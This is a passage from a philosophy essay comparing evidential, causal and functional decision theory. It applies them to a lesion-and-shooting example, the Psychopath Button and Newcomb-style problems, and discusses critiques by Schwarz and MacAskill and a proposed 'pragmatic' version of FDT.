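If a miss were only as bad as a hit is good, as in Egan's version, and a fifth of people had the lesion, the limit would be 4. With Joyce's payoffs and a lesion in one person in 100, it would be 33. So a rare lesion can greatly affect people's freedom without changing the advice. But Egan also says that most people who shoot have the lesion. If everyone who shoots could have refrained, and all free agents shoot, then most free agents have the lesion. With Egan's payoffs, free agents should then not shoot, however rare the lesion is.

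### If Mary knows that she is free

Suppose Mary knows that she is free and which model describes her population. In Model A, 20 of the 100 free agents have the lesion, so her credence that she has it should be 0.2. In Model B, 160 of the 240 free agents have it, so her credence should be 2/3.

Given that she is free, her act gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion, because free agents with and without it do the same thing. EDT and CDT therefore use the same probability for the lesion. FDT does too, since the lesion doesn't depend on what her decision procedure outputs. All three theories value shooting at 10 − 40 × 0.2 = 2 in Model A and at 10 − 40 × 2/3 ≈ −16.7 in Model B, so they recommend shooting in Model A and refraining in Model B, and these recommendations are stable.

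This agreement depends on the free agents being alike. If the lesion also affected how they reasoned, or caused some of them to make a mistake at the last moment, shooting could still be evidence of the lesion among people who know they are free.

### If she doesn't know

The theories come apart if Mary can't tell whether she is free. The values below assume that she evaluates the act of shooting under EDT and CDT, and her theory's recommendation under FDT:

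| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| EDT value of shooting | −16.7 or lower | −16.7 |
| CDT value of shooting | 2 | 2 |
| FDT gain from recommending shooting | 0.2 | −4 |

EDT goes wrong in Model A. If the free agents shoot, two-thirds of all shooters have the lesion, and if they refrain, all shooters have it. Either way, a follower of EDT refrains because of the bad results of people who could not have done anything else, even though the free agents would gain an average of 2 each by shooting.

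CDT goes wrong in Model B for the same reason as in the example about nerve. CDT's value of 2 includes hits by 720 people who can't fire. A recommendation to shoot would affect only the 240 free agents, most of whom would miss.

Only FDT gives the better advice in both models, but EDT and CDT can match it if they are used to evaluate decisions, as Hedden proposes. If everyone can *decide* to shoot, only free agents act on their decisions, and the lesion doesn't influence what people decide, then on both theories deciding to shoot is worth −4.0 in either model. Deciding to abstain is worth −4.2 in Model A and 0 in Model B. FDT's advantage therefore comes from evaluating something that happens before the lesion interferes, not from its distinctive idea that other things in the world may depend on the same function.

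Mary may also be able to find out whether she is free. Suppose that free agents shoot and that she feels her finger tightening on the trigger. In both models she should now put the probability of the lesion at 2/3. She then tries to relax her finger and succeeds. In Model A this is evidence against the lesion, because most people with the lesion who get this far can't stop. Her credence falls back to 0.2, and she should fire. In Model B everyone who gets this far can stop, so her credence stays at 2/3 and she should put the gun down.

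### Dispositions made up of choices

The lesion in these models affects whether Mary's reasoning controls her act, but her reasoning has no influence on the lesion. The Psychopath Button is different if, as Levinstein and Soares prefer, being a psychopath is a matter of what Paul would do in various circumstances. They allow that he was either born a psychopath or not, and that nothing he does now can cause that to change. But if he supposes that his procedure outputs "press", he must also suppose that he is a psychopath, so under FDT he should never press.

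Levinstein and Soares think CDT comes close to the same verdict if Paul deliberates the way Joyce describes. Suppose pressing the button is worth 1 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and he thinks all psychopaths would press it and nobody else would. He reaches equilibrium when he is just under 1% confident that he will press. They object that he might then toss a heavily biased coin and occasionally press the button.

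If psychopathy instead bypasses Paul's reasoning, the general version of the four-thirds rule applies. With one psychopath in every 1,000 people, FDT tells Paul to press unless psychopaths are about ten times as likely as other people to be free. (It is hard to combine this with Paul's belief that only a psychopath would press, unless hardly anyone in his position is free.)

Even if psychopathy consists in dispositions, one choice may not settle whether Paul is a psychopath. That presumably also depends on whether he would cheat a friend or hurt a child for fun, and those are outputs of his decision procedure for other inputs. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises the general problem of whether someone who supposes that FDT gives a different output in one decision problem should hold fixed its outputs in other problems.

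If Paul holds his dispositions in other situations fixed, pressing the button changes only one of many dispositions, and someone who is gentle in every other situation might not count as a psychopath. If he doesn't, FDT needs a rule for how far the change spreads. Schwarz warns that FDT could then recommend an act because of the advantages of choosing a different act in a different problem. Levinstein and Soares seem to accept some spreading, since they say that someone who would not do a thing in certain circumstances is not the kind of person who does similar things in similar circumstances. They may not need it for the button, because killing that many people could be enough on its own to make someone a psychopath. But they would need it for milder traits. If the button killed all impatient people, pressing it would much less clearly settle whether Paul was impatient.

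Another of Schwarz's examples, Newcomb's Revenge, shows that an outcome can depend on an agent's procedure without depending on her present choice. As in Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses between an opaque box and both boxes, and the transparent box holds $1,000. But here the opaque box contains $1,000,000 only if a demon predicted that the agent would take both boxes in the *original* Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, including followers of FDT, but followers of FDT leave with $1,000 and followers of CDT with $1,001,000.

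One commenter replies that people often reward others for being trustworthy, as the original predictor in effect does, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answers that Newcomb-like situations may be less common than this suggests, because real people care about integrity, their reputation and each other, not just money. Whoever is right, FDT has to ask whether a condition depends on what the agent's procedure outputs in *this* problem, not just whether it depends on the procedure.

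### Can FDT draw the line?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that FDT can separate the two kinds of condition in a sensible way. In one of his examples, a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes here, as with the predictor who used only eye colour. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT recommends taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although the appeal of taking one box was supposed to motivate the theory.

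Several replies accept the verdict and deny that it is a problem. A MIRI employee who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* says the agent should ask whether the predictor relies on features she can control by choosing. If the predictor relies on whether she is Scottish, she can't control that, so she gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. By the same test, she can't control whether she has the lesion.

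MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line between lesions and predictors. He imagines making a lesion-like process gradually more complicated, until it amounts to a predictor who works out what the agent will do. At some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. The MIRI employee answers that good decisions often change abruptly in this way. If one of two hotels raises its price a penny at a time, a traveller should at some point switch to the other.

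The hotel example shows that a sudden change of advice is harmless when the values behind it change gradually. The same can be true in Mary's case. Shooting had an FDT value of 2 when Alfred's guard relied on a harmless brain abnormality to decide whether to bend her sights, and −29.6 when he worked through her reasoning. If her credence in the second story is *d*, shooting is worth 2 − 31.6*d*. This value falls steadily as *d* rises, and the advice changes when *d* reaches about 6%.

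That covers a Mary who is unsure which guard she faces, but not a guard whose method really is something in between, which is the kind of case MacAskill has in mind. To handle such cases, FDT needs dependence itself to come in degrees. The researcher Abram Demski sketches how it might in a comment on the critique. Suppose a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this is connected with why a particular Scot takes both boxes. If she supposes she takes one box, she should perhaps suppose that this tenth would too. Nationality would depend on her reasoning no more than before, but the *record* of how Scots choose would depend on it slightly, probably too little to change the prediction. This seems to me the right kind of answer, but it is only a sketch, and Demski agrees that nobody has yet explained how such suppositions work in general.

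*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply to MacAskill and Schwarz posted in July 2026, tries to do without that explanation. Its version of FDT has four steps:

1. The agent works out what CDT recommends and how much that is worth.
2. She looks for things in the world that match her own decision process, in the sense that she could translate the inputs and outputs of one into those of the other.
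3. For each match, she works out which way of deciding would be best if the matching process varied with hers. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as CDT says.
4. If one of these ways of deciding beats CDT's option, she adopts the best of them. If none does, she follows CDT.

The agent can establish a match by ordinary means, such as comparing computer code, testing whether two processes ever diverge, or running randomised trials on someone who claims to predict people. A simulation of her passes these tests. A gene that is 99.9% correlated with taking both boxes fails, because nobody has seen the gene change with the decision. The smoking lesion fails for the same reason, so she smokes.

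The post uses this to answer MacAskill's other worry, that there is no fact about which function a physical object computes. He says that, on a loose enough reading, part of the US economy might be running the agent's algorithm, and she would have to suppose that the economy changed with her choice. The post replies that a match matters only if the agent can find it and gain from it, and nobody has found one between a person's brain and the economy. Anyone who claimed that Mary's lesion was computing her decision function would likewise have to show that she could find that match and gain from it.

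The proposal makes a workable distinction, but it can still give Mary the wrong advice. Nothing about the lesion matches her decision process, so she falls back on CDT. If she is in Model B and doesn't know whether she is free, shooting has a value of 2 under CDT, so she shoots. The post requires that an agent be able to carry out whatever way of deciding she adopts. It applies this requirement to the options that come from matches, and Mary's case suggests that it should also apply to CDT's option.

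### What Mary should suppose

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* makes a different complaint, that an agent who follows FDT, when considering an act, supposes that FDT recommends it *in general*, which affects everyone who follows the theory. He illustrates this with a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he ends up worse off than a follower of CDT.

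A commenter argues that the story is contradictory, because the father must have had the same reason as the son, and so must every earlier ancestor, so nobody could have started the chain. Schwarz replies that he didn't mean the connection between the generations to be certain. The example then works as long as the father's choice probably depended on FDT. If the father would have had children whatever FDT recommended, he was hardwired in the relevant sense, and his son has no reason to make himself miserable.

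Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose something more modest, that *she* is the kind of agent who chooses the act. Some possible agents do choose it, so she wouldn't have to suppose anything mathematically impossible. In Mary's case this would be a mistake, because the people who are disposed to shoot include the automatic shooters. There are two ways for her to suppose that she is one of them:

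- She can treat it as news about herself. The probability of the lesion is then 2/3 in both models, and she refrains in both, which is wrong in Model A.
- She can hold the probability of the lesion at 0.2 and imagine having the disposition anyway. She then shoots in both models, which is wrong in Model B.

If we suppose that the theory recommends shooting, we avoid both mistakes, because we leave the hardwired people as they are and change only what the free agents do. But Schwarz is right that Mary can get this result without supposing anything impossible. She can suppose that her own deliberation comes out in favour of shooting, and then ask how likely she would be to fire and whether she would hit.
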